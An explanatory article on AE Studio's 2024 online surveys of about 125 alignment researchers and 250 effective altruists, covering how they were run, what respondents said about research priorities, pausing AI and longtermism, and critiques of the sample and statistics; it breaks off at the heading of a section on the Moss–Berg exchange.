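# AE Studio's 2024 surveys of alignment researchers and effective altruists

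## How the surveys were run

In early 2024 the software company AE Studio ran two online surveys, one answered by about 125 AI alignment researchers and the other by about 250 effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which the company published in May, reported that alignment researchers did not think their field was on track, that effective altruists were unenthusiastic about longtermism, and that both groups misjudged their own members' opinions on important questions. Readers soon disputed who had answered, what the questions measured and what could be concluded from the answers.

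Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *The Alignment Project*, a grant programme page from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives much the same goal. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whether or not it makes them safer. Much alignment work prepares for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

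Effective altruism is a movement whose members (EAs) try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Their causes include malaria prevention, animal welfare, and the risks of advanced AI. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future are a central concern when deciding how to do good. Longtermists often prioritize existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Alignment researchers and EAs overlap a good deal, so AE Studio aimed its EA survey at people who were not doing technical alignment work.

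### AE Studio and neglected approaches

Judd Rosenblatt founded AE Studio in 2016 as a for-profit consultancy that builds software for clients. In an agenda published before the surveys, the company gave its size as about 150 people and said it put its profits into technology meant to increase "human agency". At first this meant brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain directly to a machine. One hope was that they would eventually make people intelligent and wise enough to solve alignment. The company says that after the rapid succession of GPT models, it no longer thought the interfaces were likely to arrive in time, and it dates its turn to alignment to 2022. Consulting profits then paid for an alignment team. In 2026, AE Studio's employer profile on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, still describes the commercial work as funding the research, though the AI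 Alignment Foundation, a nonprofit that AE Studio founded, now also takes outside grants.

Before it ran the surveys, AE Studio had publicly argued in its agenda that researchers had explored only a small part of the space of plausible alignment ideas. It also argued that the dominant research programmes might be local maxima, meaning that they were better than similar approaches but worse than some very different one. The company wanted to pursue what it calls neglected approaches, which are ideas that it thinks are plausible but that few people work on. Its ten examples included reverse-engineering the brain mechanisms behind empathy and lobbying government to fund alignment research.

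A short calculation backed this up. Suppose there are *n* plausible approaches, that researchers have properly explored *k* of them, and that each of the remaining *n* − *k* has some small, independent probability *p*ᵢ of being crucial. The probability that at least one of the unexplored approaches is crucial is then

1 − ∏ (1 − *p*ᵢ)

where the product runs over all *n* − *k* of them. With 100 unexplored approaches at 1% each, that comes to about 63%. With 1,000 it passes 99%. AE Studio called the model highly simplified, but drew from it the policy of taking "many shots on goal".

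AE Studio wrote that it wanted to know which habits of thought were common among alignment researchers, partly because these might help show which promising directions the field was overlooking. The results post repeats that its authors are "personally excited about pursuing neglected approaches", and adds that they tried to balance a straightforward presentation of the results with their own views of what the results meant. AE Studio remains committed to neglected approaches, and its website still uses a figure from the alignment survey to explain why it pursues them.

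### Invitations, dates and donations

Cameron Berg, a researcher at AE Studio, posted the first invitation on 3 February 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers discuss their work. Berg (2024), in *Survey for alignment researchers*, described a short, anonymous Google Form that would take five to ten minutes. AE Studio's later version of the post, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, changed the estimate to ten to fifteen minutes. One respondent who also answered the optional written questions took thirty. On 22 February, Cameron B, Judd R and Hodgeson (2024) posted a similar invitation, *Survey for EAs*, on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. AE Studio recruited virtually all of its respondents by posting on these two forums, so the respondents were self-selected, which later became a criticism of the results.

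AE Studio offered respondents two incentives. They could request a personal report comparing their results with the community's, and for each eligible respondent AE Studio would donate $40 to an organisation the respondent chose from a list. The alignment form listed AI safety organisations, and the EA form listed a wider range of charities and funds.

On 9 March, with about $10,000 raised, the company paused the donations but kept the forms open. When a reader asked on the EA Forum whether further answers were still useful, Berg replied that the pause was due to the budget and that the form would stay open until the analysis was complete, probably in another week or two. Berg (2024) posted the joint results on LessWrong on 3 May, and the EA Forum version followed on 4 May. The post says the surveys were launched "last month", but both invitations date from February. *Key takeaways from our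 alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), published on the company's own site on 3 May, is a separate account of the alignment survey.

According to a footnote to the results, eligible alignment researchers had to be currently grant-funded, and eligible effective altruists had to be actively involved in one specific cause area for more than five hours a week.

These rules determined only whether AE Studio donated, and answers from people who didn't meet them still went into the data. Early on, EA Forum user tobycrisford described giving away all income above a cap and volunteering a few hours a month for an animal charity, and asked whether the survey was meant for such people. Berg answered that the company had wanted an unambiguous cutoff for the donation and would not discount or exclude anyone below it. Another user, Jason, noted that a person could easily work five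 hours a week across several causes without reaching five in any one, and Berg agreed to add an option for that. On LessWrong, a reader asked whether someone who had taken an introductory course or was on a training programme counted as an alignment researcher. Berg said the form had places to indicate this and encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part.

The donations came to $10,280. On the alignment side, 93 respondents directed $3,720, and the most popular choice was AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in the field, which 37 of them chose. On the EA side, 164 respondents directed $6,560, and 33 chose a fund for the top charities of the evaluator GiveWell, which came just ahead of funds for animals. That leaves roughly 30 alignment respondents and 85 EAs in the data who directed no donation. Some will not have met the eligibility rule and others will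 have answered after 9 March, but the published totals do not separate them. The analysis generally used both full samples, and AE Studio reported that stricter exclusion rules made no statistical difference to the key results.

### The questionnaire

The two forms had largely the same structure. They opened with demographic questions, including what role respondents had in the community and how long and how deeply they had been involved. Respondents also gave their age, gender and political leaning, and alignment researchers could name their employer.

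A long block of psychological scales followed. The largest was the Big Five, the most widely used model of personality, which scores people on openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion). An updated Moral Foundations Questionnaire measured what people draw on when they make moral judgements. AE Studio scored it on three factors: traditionalism (respect for authority and custom), compassion (care for the vulnerable) and liberty (individual freedom and resistance to government control).

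Shorter scales measured self-control, willingness to take risks and communal orientation, which is roughly how much people attend to one another's needs. For patience, AE Studio used part of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, in which people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Their choices give a discount rate, *k*, which is lower for more patient people. In the usual model, a sum *A* received after *D* days is worth *A* / (1 + *kD*) today, so someone with a *k* of 0.01 would value $50 in a hundred days at $25 now.

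The last part covered controversies within the two communities. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and causes or research directions from "very unpromising" to "very promising". For a few questions they chose an answer instead, such as the single quality they thought makes a person most effective.

The alignment form ended with three optional written questions, which asked what the field neglects and why, how the typical alignment researcher differs from other people, and whether the respondent had anything to add. AE Studio had a language model summarise the answers, explaining that there was a lot of text and that the company already had strong views on these questions. It published the anonymised answers next to the summary.

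### Own views and predicted views

Unlike in an ordinary opinion poll, respondents answered the community questions twice. They first gave their own view, in the form "I think X", and later predicted the community's view, in the form "I think the community believes X".

In an example Berg and colleagues give from the alignment form, the first version read "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment". The second put "I think the alignment research community as a whole believes" before the same claim. A respondent who doubted the claim but expected colleagues to be more hopeful might somewhat disagree with the first version and somewhat agree with the second.

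Pooling everyone's answers to the first version gives the distribution of respondents' own views, which AE Studio calls the "ground truth". Pooling the answers to the second gives the distribution of predicted views. If the community knows itself well, the two distributions should be similar. AE Studio calls differences between them misprediction. It says it was looking for something like the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many other people share one's opinions, though the design detects errors in any direction.

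AE Studio used standard significance tests to check whether a gap was larger than chance would produce. The reported *U* values come from the Mann–Whitney test, which suits answers that have an order but no natural unit. The test pairs every answer in one distribution with every answer in the other and counts how often the first is higher, with a tie counting as half. For two identical distributions, the count would be half the number of pairs. The further the count is from that, the harder it is to attribute the gap to chance.

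Respondents made each prediction by choosing one point on the five-point scale for the community "as a whole", rather than estimating what share of their colleagues would agree. The authors suggested that a more precise tool might let people predict the full distribution of answers, since respondents can differ in how they reduce a varied community to one answer.

### The points tally

To rank causes and research directions, AE Studio converted the ratings into points: −2 for "very unpromising", −1 for "somewhat unpromising", 0 for the middle option, +1 for "somewhat promising" and +2 for "very promising". It then added up each cause's points across all respondents. It did the same with the predicted ratings, so each cause had an actual total and a predicted one.

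If four of ten respondents call a cause very promising, three call it somewhat promising, two choose the middle and one calls it somewhat unpromising, the cause scores 8 + 3 + 0 − 1 = 10 points out of a possible 20. With 250 respondents, the maximum would be 500. The total doesn't show how much respondents disagree. A cause scores zero if everyone rates it in the middle, but also if half call it very promising and half call it very unpromising. The EA Forum version of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* calls the tally a "points-based simplification" and says where to find the full distributions. In some places the authors instead give averages on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 is the middle.

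Respondents rated each cause separately. As Berg pointed out on the EA Forum, someone could validly have called every cause on the list very promising. The ranking comes from the totals, and respondents did not rank the causes themselves.

EAs rated the movement's main causes, including global health and development, animal welfare, AI risk and existential risk in general. Alignment researchers rated four families of research that AE Studio took from *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*. The first covers work to understand existing models, by testing what they do (evaluations) or studying their inner workings (interpretability). The second covers work to control the AI, for instance by removing deception or editing the model. The third, "make the AI solve it", would hand much of the alignment problem to AI systems. The fourth is theory, such as work on provably safe designs.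 AE Studio expected that its own neglected approaches would probably all fall under theory.

### An exploratory project with open data

AE Studio described the project as "descriptive and exploratory in nature", intended to give a broad sense of how the two communities think. The authors presented the findings in what they considered their order of importance. They called the write-up a first pass and asked for narrower follow-up studies, by themselves and others, to replicate and refine the main results. They specifically asked for independent replication of the findings on longtermism.

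AE Studio published everything, as it had promised in both invitations. The public code repository *alignment survey dashboard* contains the anonymised answers to both surveys and the code for an analysis tool that runs in a web browser. Readers can use the tool to filter respondents, for example by years of experience, and to compare the distributions of their own and predicted views. The tool can also test whether personality scores predict opinions, and it sends questions typed in plain English to GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time.

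## What alignment researchers said about their field, and what AE Studio concluded

The roughly 125 alignment respondents saw the most promise in evaluations and interpretability, which aim to understand existing models. Work on controlling or editing models came second, having AI solve alignment came third, and theory came last. Respondents accurately predicted that their colleagues would choose this order, although they misjudged their colleagues on several other questions.

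### The four research categories

AE Studio took the categories from *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a long 2023 index of active research programmes. The control category ranges from the training methods companies already use on chatbots to attempts to keep a model's goals stable in unfamiliar situations.

In early 2024, the best-known attempt to have AI solve alignment was OpenAI's Superalignment project, which aimed to build and align an automated alignment researcher of about human ability. Theoretical alignment work includes provably safe designs, mathematical models of agents and cooperation, and research on corrigibility, which means getting a powerful system to keep accepting correction.

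The review warns that its categories overlap substantially. It lists activation engineering, which steers a model by changing its internal signals as it runs, under both understanding and control. The categories also differ greatly in size. By the review's rough guesses, about 1,000 people worked on ordinary chatbot training methods, while many theory programmes had five people or fewer. Respondents rated each category as a whole, so they could not rate one theory programme higher than the rest.

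The ranking has some outside support. In a LessWrong comment on the results, a representative of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, reported that its applicants and interested mentors for summer 2024 had similar priorities, with understanding existing models at the top and theory at the bottom. Some of them may also have answered AE Studio's survey, since 26 of its respondents chose MATS for their donation.

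AE Studio also found that less patient respondents were slightly keener on theory (*r* = 0.19, *p* = 0.03). It suggested that people who discount the future more might feel less urgency about alignment and so be more open to impractical work. But the correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in answers, and with so many scales and opinions to compare, a few correlations of this size would turn up by chance.

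### Progress, pace and timelines

Respondents generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that it covered the space of plausible approaches well. AE Studio gave no percentages for these answers in its results post. In 2025, however, it wrote on its alignment site that fewer than one in ten of the "top alignment researchers" it had surveyed believed today's methods would solve the core problem before AGI. In a copy of that text on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the figure links to the 2024 results. The company's current site repeats the figure without a date or any mention of the survey.

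The website's wording is stronger than the survey's. AE Studio invited anyone associated with alignment, so "top" is hard to justify. The survey question was also about the direction of research, while the website's claim is about current methods. A researcher might think the field is on track because it will develop better methods. The result doesn't mean that nine in ten respondents disagreed, either, because the scale had a middle option.

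Respondents were nonetheless more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. The two results are compatible because a researcher can expect significant progress and still doubt that it will be enough. AE Studio ended its post with the more hopeful result and encouraged researchers to keep going.

More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", though support was weaker among those who had published a paper. On the EA Forum, Yanni asked whether this was a double-barrelled question, one that asks two things but allows only one answer. Berg replied that AE Studio wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace of capabilities progress acceptable, and that the "or" did no harm for that purpose. He agreed that the question could not separate support for a full pause from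 support for a slowdown. This is a fair defence of the question, but AE Studio's heading for the result, "Alignment researchers support a pause", overstates it.

AE Studio also tried to predict respondents' opinions from their personality and moral scores, using a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The model did better than chance, and the liberty score was the most useful predictor for the pause question. One EA Forum reader thought alignment researchers' relatively high liberty scores helped explain why so many of them don't support PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Berg pointed out that the sample broadly did support pausing or slowing. We also can't tell from this analysis whether people who valued liberty were more or less keen on a pause, because a predictor's importance doesn't indicate the direction of the relationship.

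Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. Answers about superintelligent AI followed a similar pattern. AE Studio summarized the result as alignment researchers "think AGI >5 years away", which again goes a little too far. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement rather than giving a probability, so someone who gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by early 2029 could reasonably have disagreed and still have treated the matter as urgent. AE Studio suggested that if most researchers are planning on having more than five years, it might be worth funding "expedited" research in case they don't.

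### Alignment and capabilities research

Alignment researchers have long worried that their own work might speed up AI. AE Studio asked respondents whether they agreed with two statements: that researchers should not do alignment work that has some probability of also advancing capabilities, and that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents generally disagreed with both, though they had predicted that the community would see the two kinds of work as incompatible.

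AE Studio interpreted this to mean that researchers think capabilities work is already moving so fast that alignment research is unlikely to add much to it. That would fit with the support for slowing down, but there are simpler explanations. Almost any useful AI research has some probability of advancing capabilities, so a respondent could reject the first statement just because it would forbid nearly everything. Two respondents also told AE Studio that the capabilities questions were unclear, and AE Studio acknowledged in a footnote that this may have added noise.

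AE Studio had a stake in this result too. It called the mismatch particularly interesting for its own agenda, and it now argues that alignment will survive in self-improving systems only if it also makes them more capable. The survey answers show that respondents tolerated some overlap between the two kinds of research, but not that they thought it was desirable.

### Other disciplines, intelligence and the written answers

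More than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, again a higher share than respondents had predicted. When the MATS representative asked how this might happen, Berg said few respondents had made practical proposals, but some had named fields such as neuroscience, game theory, behavioural science, law and philosophy. One had complained that the computer scientists who dominate alignment "don't know much about human nature".

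Women were more likely than men to want a multidisciplinary field. They were also slightly less likely to see alignment as a matter of control rather than coexistence, or to think that it requires a technical background. AE Studio took this as a reason to recruit more women. However, men outnumbered women almost nine to one, so the comparison is based on only about a dozen women.

Respondents also chose the quality they thought made a person most effective, and predicted what the community would choose. In both surveys, they overestimated how often others would choose high intelligence and underestimated how often others would choose qualities such as work ethic, collaboration and people skills. AE Studio thought respondents probably saw intelligence as necessary but not sufficient, while assuming their colleagues thought it was nearly enough. It advised people who hire or fund researchers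 to take note. The MATS representative said the findings on soft skills and work ethic were generally consistent with a forthcoming summary of MATS's interviews about the field's hiring needs.

The size of the gap is less certain. In the joint results, AE Studio gave a factor of about 2.5 for EAs and said the effect was more dramatic among them than among alignment researchers. But in the alignment-only account on the company's site, Berg and colleagues give the same 2.5 for alignment researchers, whose figure should be smaller if the joint post is right. The format could also exaggerate the gap. If 30% of a community chose intelligence, and that was the most popular answer, a respondent who knew this would sensibly predict "intelligence" for the community. If everybody did so, 100% would predict intelligence, more than three times the true share, even though nobody had misjudged the community.

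The optional written answers were more critical of the field. According to AE Studio's summary, respondents described a small, insular community that lacked coordination and gave a few thought leaders too much influence. They worried that it had weak ways of correcting itself and no objective measure of research impact. Some thought unclear standards for who counts as an alignment researcher rewarded good communicators over people making real progress. Others suggested neglected topics, including more brain-like AI, which AE Studio was "excited" to see.

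AE Studio selected these points from the language model's summary and called its selection "opinionated". It did not say how many respondents made each complaint, so the list is useful as a record of grievances but can't show how common any of them were.

### AE Studio's case for neglected approaches

*The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* (Berg, 2023) set out AE Studio's argument on LessWrong in December 2023, and the company regarded the survey results as further support for it.

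The alignment researchers surveyed doubt that their field will succeed in time, and they think existing agendas leave many possible approaches unexplored. Hiring more people to work on those agendas would not fill the gaps. AE Studio considers the respondents well informed about the field because they accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues favoured.

AE Studio suspects that researchers who doubt the field's progress still prefer its most popular work, evaluations and interpretability, because it offers progress that is tangible, measurable and prestigious in the short term. Choosing this work makes sense for each researcher, but the field may end up at a "local optimum", improving an approach that will never solve the problem. Funding may make this worse. The MATS representative wrote that funders seemed to have a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms.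 If so, good ideas might go untested for reasons that have little to do with their merits, and a company that can fund research from its own profits would be well placed to try them.

AE Studio also warned against reading too much into the ranking, such as by concluding that theorists should switch to interpretability. It called the respondents an "idiosyncratic set of current alignment researchers" who were judging options within one framework. A reader of *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* pointed out that the framework had omitted self-other overlap, an attempt to make AI more honest by having it represent itself and others in similar ways. Self-other overlap later became one of AE Studio's main projects.

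The survey gives good evidence of dissatisfaction, but much weaker evidence for AE Studio's remedy. A field can be off track because it has too few people or too little time, or because AI is advancing too fast for any research to keep up. Many respondents wanted to slow AI down, so a good number may have been thinking about its pace. The answer about poor coverage supports the remedy better, because it concerns gaps in the research itself. But respondents could think coverage was poor without believing that the missing approaches should be funded ahead of existing ones.

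Respondents also ranked theory last, and AE Studio expected its own neglected approaches to fall in that category. The company can reasonably reply that a neglected approach is bound to be unpopular. But then the ranking can't support the company's case either, because AE Studio could also have read high marks for theory as an endorsement.

AE Studio probably put its ideas in the wrong category. Its agenda included reverse-engineering human empathy, and the 2023 review had listed similar work on human social instincts under "control". Another of its ideas was to bring neuroscientists into interpretability. The review's 2025 edition classes AE Studio's programme, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, as engineering and lists it under *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* rather than theory. So the low marks for theory are weak evidence of what respondents would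 have thought of AE Studio's actual projects.

The "many shots on goal" calculation gives a 63% chance of finding a crucial idea, but it assumes that researchers pursue all 100 unexplored approaches. If they pursue ten, the chance falls to just under 10%. It also assumes that each approach has a 1% chance of being crucial, which nothing in the survey supports. At 0.01% each, all 100 would give only about 1%. Finally, it assumes that the approaches are independent, and they may not be. If there is an even chance that AGI arrives before any of them is ready, the 63% drops to about 32%.

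*Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a reply to AE Studio's 2023 post, accepts the case for making many bets but argues that one must also limit the damage each bet could do, because solving some problems might make things worse. AE Studio had partly anticipated this objection. It conceded that brain-computer interfaces, for example, could make bad actors more competent or help AI systems manipulate people, and wrote that an agenda is not viable if it can't avoid such risks. However, the simple calculation leaves out these risks and counts every additional attempt as a gain.

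### Newer polls and the five-year window

Newer polls may eventually show whether opinion has changed. The research group CaML (Compassion in Machine Learning) has been running monthly polls on alignment, one of which went to a panel of 15 researchers as well as to EA Forum readers. In some questions, CaML asks where the next dollar would be best spent, which is more relevant to AE Studio's argument than a rating of how promising a field is. One reader objected that he could not answer because the terms were so vague that AGI might already exist or might never arrive, depending on the definition. AE Studio's timeline question has the same problem, as its results post contains no definition of AGI.

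The five-year period in that question ends in early 2029. If AGI arrives before then, AE Studio's suggestion of funding faster research will have been good, but many of the slower neglected approaches will not have had time to produce results.

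## Whether the respondents represent alignment researchers

AE Studio reported the answers of about 125 volunteers as the views of "alignment researchers", which is fair only if the volunteers resembled the rest of the field. Soon after the results appeared, a LessWrong commenter guessed that the respondents were mostly junior and not deeply involved, and that the survey's "alignment researchers" and "org leaders" were far from the people readers would picture.

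### Why established researchers might have stayed away

The commenter had started the survey and given up. They found it long, thought some questions were poorly phrased, and had no interest in several of the required ones. They expected other busy people to give up too, leaving a sample of people who valued their time less. They also thought the sponsorship of AE Studio, a for-profit newcomer that few researchers had heard of, would deter people from responding and might make some respondents less candid. The commenter expected the leaders in the sample to run young, poorly funded and sometimes informal groups.

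The commenter added that surveying junior and part-time people is legitimate and useful. They also called their whole comment speculation, and said they wrote it on a phone after skimming the post, with a hazy memory of the survey form.

Other people's timings partly support the complaint about length. AE Studio had advertised ten to fifteen minutes. Besides the respondent who needed thirty with the optional questions, another took twenty, and Berg said it usually took ten to twenty. One of these two respondents pointed out that people who comment on a survey may not be typical of those who take it. We don't know how many people gave up or what they thought about alignment, because a Google Form passes on only the answers that people submit.

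### AE Studio's defence of the sample

Berg replied that a person's expectations while filling in a form are weak evidence of who will eventually complete it. About 80% of the alignment respondents were funded for their work, and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Berg thought these were more or less the people AE Studio had set out to reach. AE Studio also reported that 18% of respondents were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. Respondents' workplaces included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

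Berg noted that a $40 donation for fifteen minutes of a respondent's time comes to $160 an hour, roughly the pay of someone earning $330,000 a year. Taking part would have been a good use of time for a researcher who gives to charity anyway.

These figures make it unlikely that the sample was mostly hobbyists, but they are less informative about seniority. Only about 40% of the alignment respondents had been involved for two years or more, while about a third had between one and two years' experience and about a quarter had a year or less. Most were under 30. That might be normal for a young field that was growing quickly, but it fits the commenter's guess about junior respondents better than Berg's reply suggests.

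The list of employers is also limited evidence that the respondents were representative, because it doesn't show how many worked at each organisation. It has 25 entries but only 24 organisations, since AI Safety Camp appears both under its full name and as "AISC". An organisation needed only one respondent to appear, so 24 people could account for the entire list. The list shows that the survey reached many parts of the field, but OpenAI might have supplied one respondent or ten. Google DeepMind, which had a large safety team, is missing, though some of its staff may have taken part, since respondents did not have to name their employer.

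About 22 respondents, more than one in six, helped to lead an organisation. Large laboratories have few leaders per researcher, so the sample probably includes many small organisations, unless leaders were unusually keen to respond. AE Studio did not publish the organisations' sizes. It reported a "pocket of extremely optimistic alignment org leaders", meaning people with an optimistic temperament, and suggested that this was an important quality in a good leader. The evidence for that suggestion is weak, because there were so few leaders and some may have headed groups of two or three.

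### AI Safety Camp and the $40 donation

An EA Forum reader raised a more specific worry. The reader had taken the survey after seeing it promoted in AI Safety Camp's private Slack, and was "strongly motivated" by the $40 donation because the camp was short of money, but was unsure whether they had done enough alignment work to count as an alignment researcher. The camp had received more donations than any other organisation, so the reader thought similar responses might have skewed the sample.

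AI Safety Camp needed the money. It said in an appeal for funds that its organisers would otherwise have to move on, which would probably end the programme. The survey raised $1,480 for the camp, about 5% of the $28,000 threshold it was trying to reach. By the end of April 2024, the organisers had announced another edition.

Berg thought the appeal might explain the camp's popularity, and noted that only 7 of 124 respondents had said they were involved with it. Seven is a minimum, because former participants could still be in the Slack without describing themselves as involved, and the reader who raised the problem shows how someone could reach the survey that way. Of the 93 people who directed a donation, 37 (40%) chose the camp. If all 37 had come through the camp, they would make up 30% of the full sample.

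They probably did not all come that way. Anyone who had read the appeal had a reason to choose the camp, including senior researchers who wanted more people to enter the field. The other donations went to MATS (26 people), FAR AI (11), the Center for AI Safety (8), the Future of Humanity Institute (6) and Catalyze Impact (5). An OpenAI employee could not send the $40 to OpenAI, so people's choices do not reliably show where they worked. Still, two-thirds of donors picked either AI Safety Camp or MATS, both of which train newcomers, as one would expect if many respondents had recently been newcomers.

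### How the mix of respondents changes the pause result

The same EA Forum reader used AE Studio's analysis tool to check whether experience affected respondents' answers. About 55% of those who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. The reader asked which group the analysis should rely on. Berg replied that both figures were interesting in their own right.

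The overall figure depends on how many respondents had published. If *p* is the published share, total support is

55*p* + 75(1 − *p*) = 75 − 20*p* per cent.

If half of respondents had published, support would be 65%. If 80% had, it would be 59%, and AE Studio could no longer report that more than 60% agreed. On these numbers, a majority would still agree even if every respondent had published.

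That is reassuring only if 55% is the right figure for published researchers in general. If about 60 respondents had published, chance could move the figure by 13 points either way, so a majority of published researchers might oppose a pause or have no view. Published researchers who answered a survey on LessWrong may also differ from those who didn't, and reweighting can't correct for that.

AE Studio said, and Berg repeated to the reader, that stricter exclusion rules made no statistical difference to its key results. The 20-point gap doesn't contradict this, because the pause question was not one of the seven key results. But the same limit applies here, since filtering can only compare respondents with one another. If experienced researchers who disliked the form also held different opinions, they would be missing from every filtered version of the data.

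### Sampling error and the size of the field

For a random sample of 125 people, the usual 95% margin of error on a result near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 125) ≈ 0.088,

or about 9 percentage points. The formula describes the luck of the draw when every member of a population is equally likely to be chosen. AE Studio's respondents chose themselves. With a hundred times as many volunteers the margin would shrink to less than one point, but if people who wanted a pause were twice as likely to volunteer, the result would be just as wrong as before.

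A LessWrong reader asked how many alignment researchers there were and what percentage of them the survey had reached, but got no answer. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an EA Forum post that predates OpenAI's Superalignment project, guessed that there were 300 alignment researchers in the world. By that estimate, AE Studio reached about 42% of the field.

That share seems too high. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* describes a two-question survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 (38%) replied. It would be surprising if a much longer form, posted publicly by a little-known company, had got a higher response rate. The field had probably grown since the guess of 300, and AE Studio's open invitation must have brought in people whom a stricter count would leave out.

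The number of alignment researchers depends heavily on the definition. Counting everyone who works on ordinary chatbot training (roughly 1,000 people, according to a guess in the 2023 review) would more than triple the figure of 300. The label can be broadened in other ways too. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, one of CaML's monthly polls, includes the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo in its panel of "alignment researchers".

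We can still calculate how different the non-respondents would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose that the field had 300 people, that all 125 respondents belonged to it, and that 60% of respondents (75 people) supported a pause or slowdown. Support across the field would then fall below half if fewer than 75 of the other 175 people (about 43%) agreed. That is plausible, given how much support varied with publication.

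The finding that few alignment researchers think the field is on track is more robust. If one in ten respondents thought it was, that is about 12 people. For half the field to think so, 138 of the 175 non-respondents, or 79%, would have to agree with them. Nothing in the survey or the comments suggests that non-respondents were that optimistic.

If the field has 1,000 people, however, the figure drops to 56%. Many people who train commercial chatbots don't read LessWrong, and they may well think better of current methods than its readers do. So the pessimistic result is fairly reliable for the small community around LessWrong, but much less reliable for everyone whose job involves making AI systems behave as intended.

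### Comparison with MATS

The MATS representative who commented on the results provided one of the few outside comparisons, the ratio of men to women. In winter 2023–24, it was 4 to 1 among MATS scholars and 12 to 1 among MATS mentors, who are established researchers. The ratio in AE Studio's sample was almost 9 to 1, closer to that of the mentors.

This counts slightly against the sceptical commenter. If the respondents had been mainly trainees, we would expect a larger share of women, especially since men outnumbered women among MATS applicants by only 4.6 to 1 that winter and 2.6 to 1 for summer 2024. When Berg split the survey sample by experience, the ratio was nearer 5 to 1 at the six-month mark and 8 to 1 at one year. Berg did not say which side of each split these figures described, but they would fit with women being more common among the newest respondents. The sample included so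 few women, though, that a few more or fewer would change the ratio a lot.

MATS collected its data separately, so the match between the two groups' research preferences is better evidence about the ranking than filtering AE Studio's own data could provide. But MATS draws on the same community, so the match can't show what people outside that community prefer.

MATS later broke down the interests of 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. Interest in mechanistic interpretability skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance most towards women. Women were also more interested than men in cooperative AI, which the representative thought matched AE Studio's finding about control and coexistence. The larger MATS dataset is useful support for that finding, although an interest in cooperative AI is not quite the same as an opinion about what alignment is for.

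### The claim about "top alignment researchers"

AE Studio later called its respondents "top alignment researchers" on its website, when reporting that fewer than one in ten of them thought today's methods would be enough. Some may have been top researchers, but the survey did not select for that. It set no minimum for publications, citations or seniority, and a quarter of the sample had been doing alignment work for a year or less. Even Berg's defence claimed only that most respondents were funded and had some experience. Berg has also generalised beyond the sample in defending one of AE Studio's own projects, writing that most other alignment researchers agree that no existing agenda has worked out how to build safe AI. That is plausible, and the survey provides some evidence for it, but the data don't show that the respondents were top researchers.

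AE Studio could test the claim with its own analysis tool by publishing the answers of respondents who had several years' experience, had published papers or led an organisation. The numbers would be small, so among the about 22 leaders, for example, "fewer than one in ten" would mean at most two people.

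## What effective altruists said, compared with Rethink Priorities' surveys

About 250 effective altruists answered AE Studio's other survey. They saw the most promise in global health and development, animal welfare, and work on how to choose causes and give effectively, but they expected the EA community to favour AI risk and existential risk. David Moss, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, which runs the recurring EA Survey, soon objected that his much larger samples gave different results.

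### How respondents rated longtermist causes

On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents gave AI risk an average of 3.84 and predicted that the community would give it 4.43. With 250 respondents, those averages work out to about 210 and 360 points in AE Studio's tally. AE Studio stressed that most EAs still considered AI risk "somewhat promising", though they preferred several other causes.

They were less enthusiastic about making longtermism central to the movement. About 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be EA's primary focus, and about 45% disagreed. AE Studio's results post also gives about 25% agreement with a statement welcoming EA's shift towards longtermism, but Berg, commenting on the EA Forum as Cameron B, put it at about 30%, with 35% disagreeing. The two agreement figures differ by about a dozen people. In Berg's figures, those who disagreed also outnumber those who agreed by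 about a dozen, a gap that chance could easily produce even in a random sample. The answers about primary focus are much clearer, with about 112 people disagreeing and 62 agreeing.

AE Studio wrote that respondents had predicted more than 40% agreement with both statements. But each respondent picked a single answer for the whole community, so that figure must be the share of respondents who expected the community to agree, not an estimate of how many EAs agree. We can't compare it directly with the 25%.

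Respondents' opinions also varied widely on whether the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor, reflected deeper problems in effective altruism. They agreed more about skills. They thought expertise in a top problem was the most valuable skill to acquire, and correctly predicted that others would agree. They overestimated how much the community valued research and coding, and underestimated how much it valued communicating ideas and being good with people.

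AE Studio suspected that funding explained the gap between respondents' own ratings of causes and their predictions of the community's ratings. Funding matched the predictions more closely than the ratings, because large funders such as Open Philanthropy cared more about existential risk than the typical EA did. EAs might have mistaken the funders' priorities for the community's. The company had no obvious reason to want this result, since it said it hoped for far more spending on AI safety, and Berg wrote that he and his colleagues would have liked stronger support for longtermism.

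### The exchange between Moss and Berg

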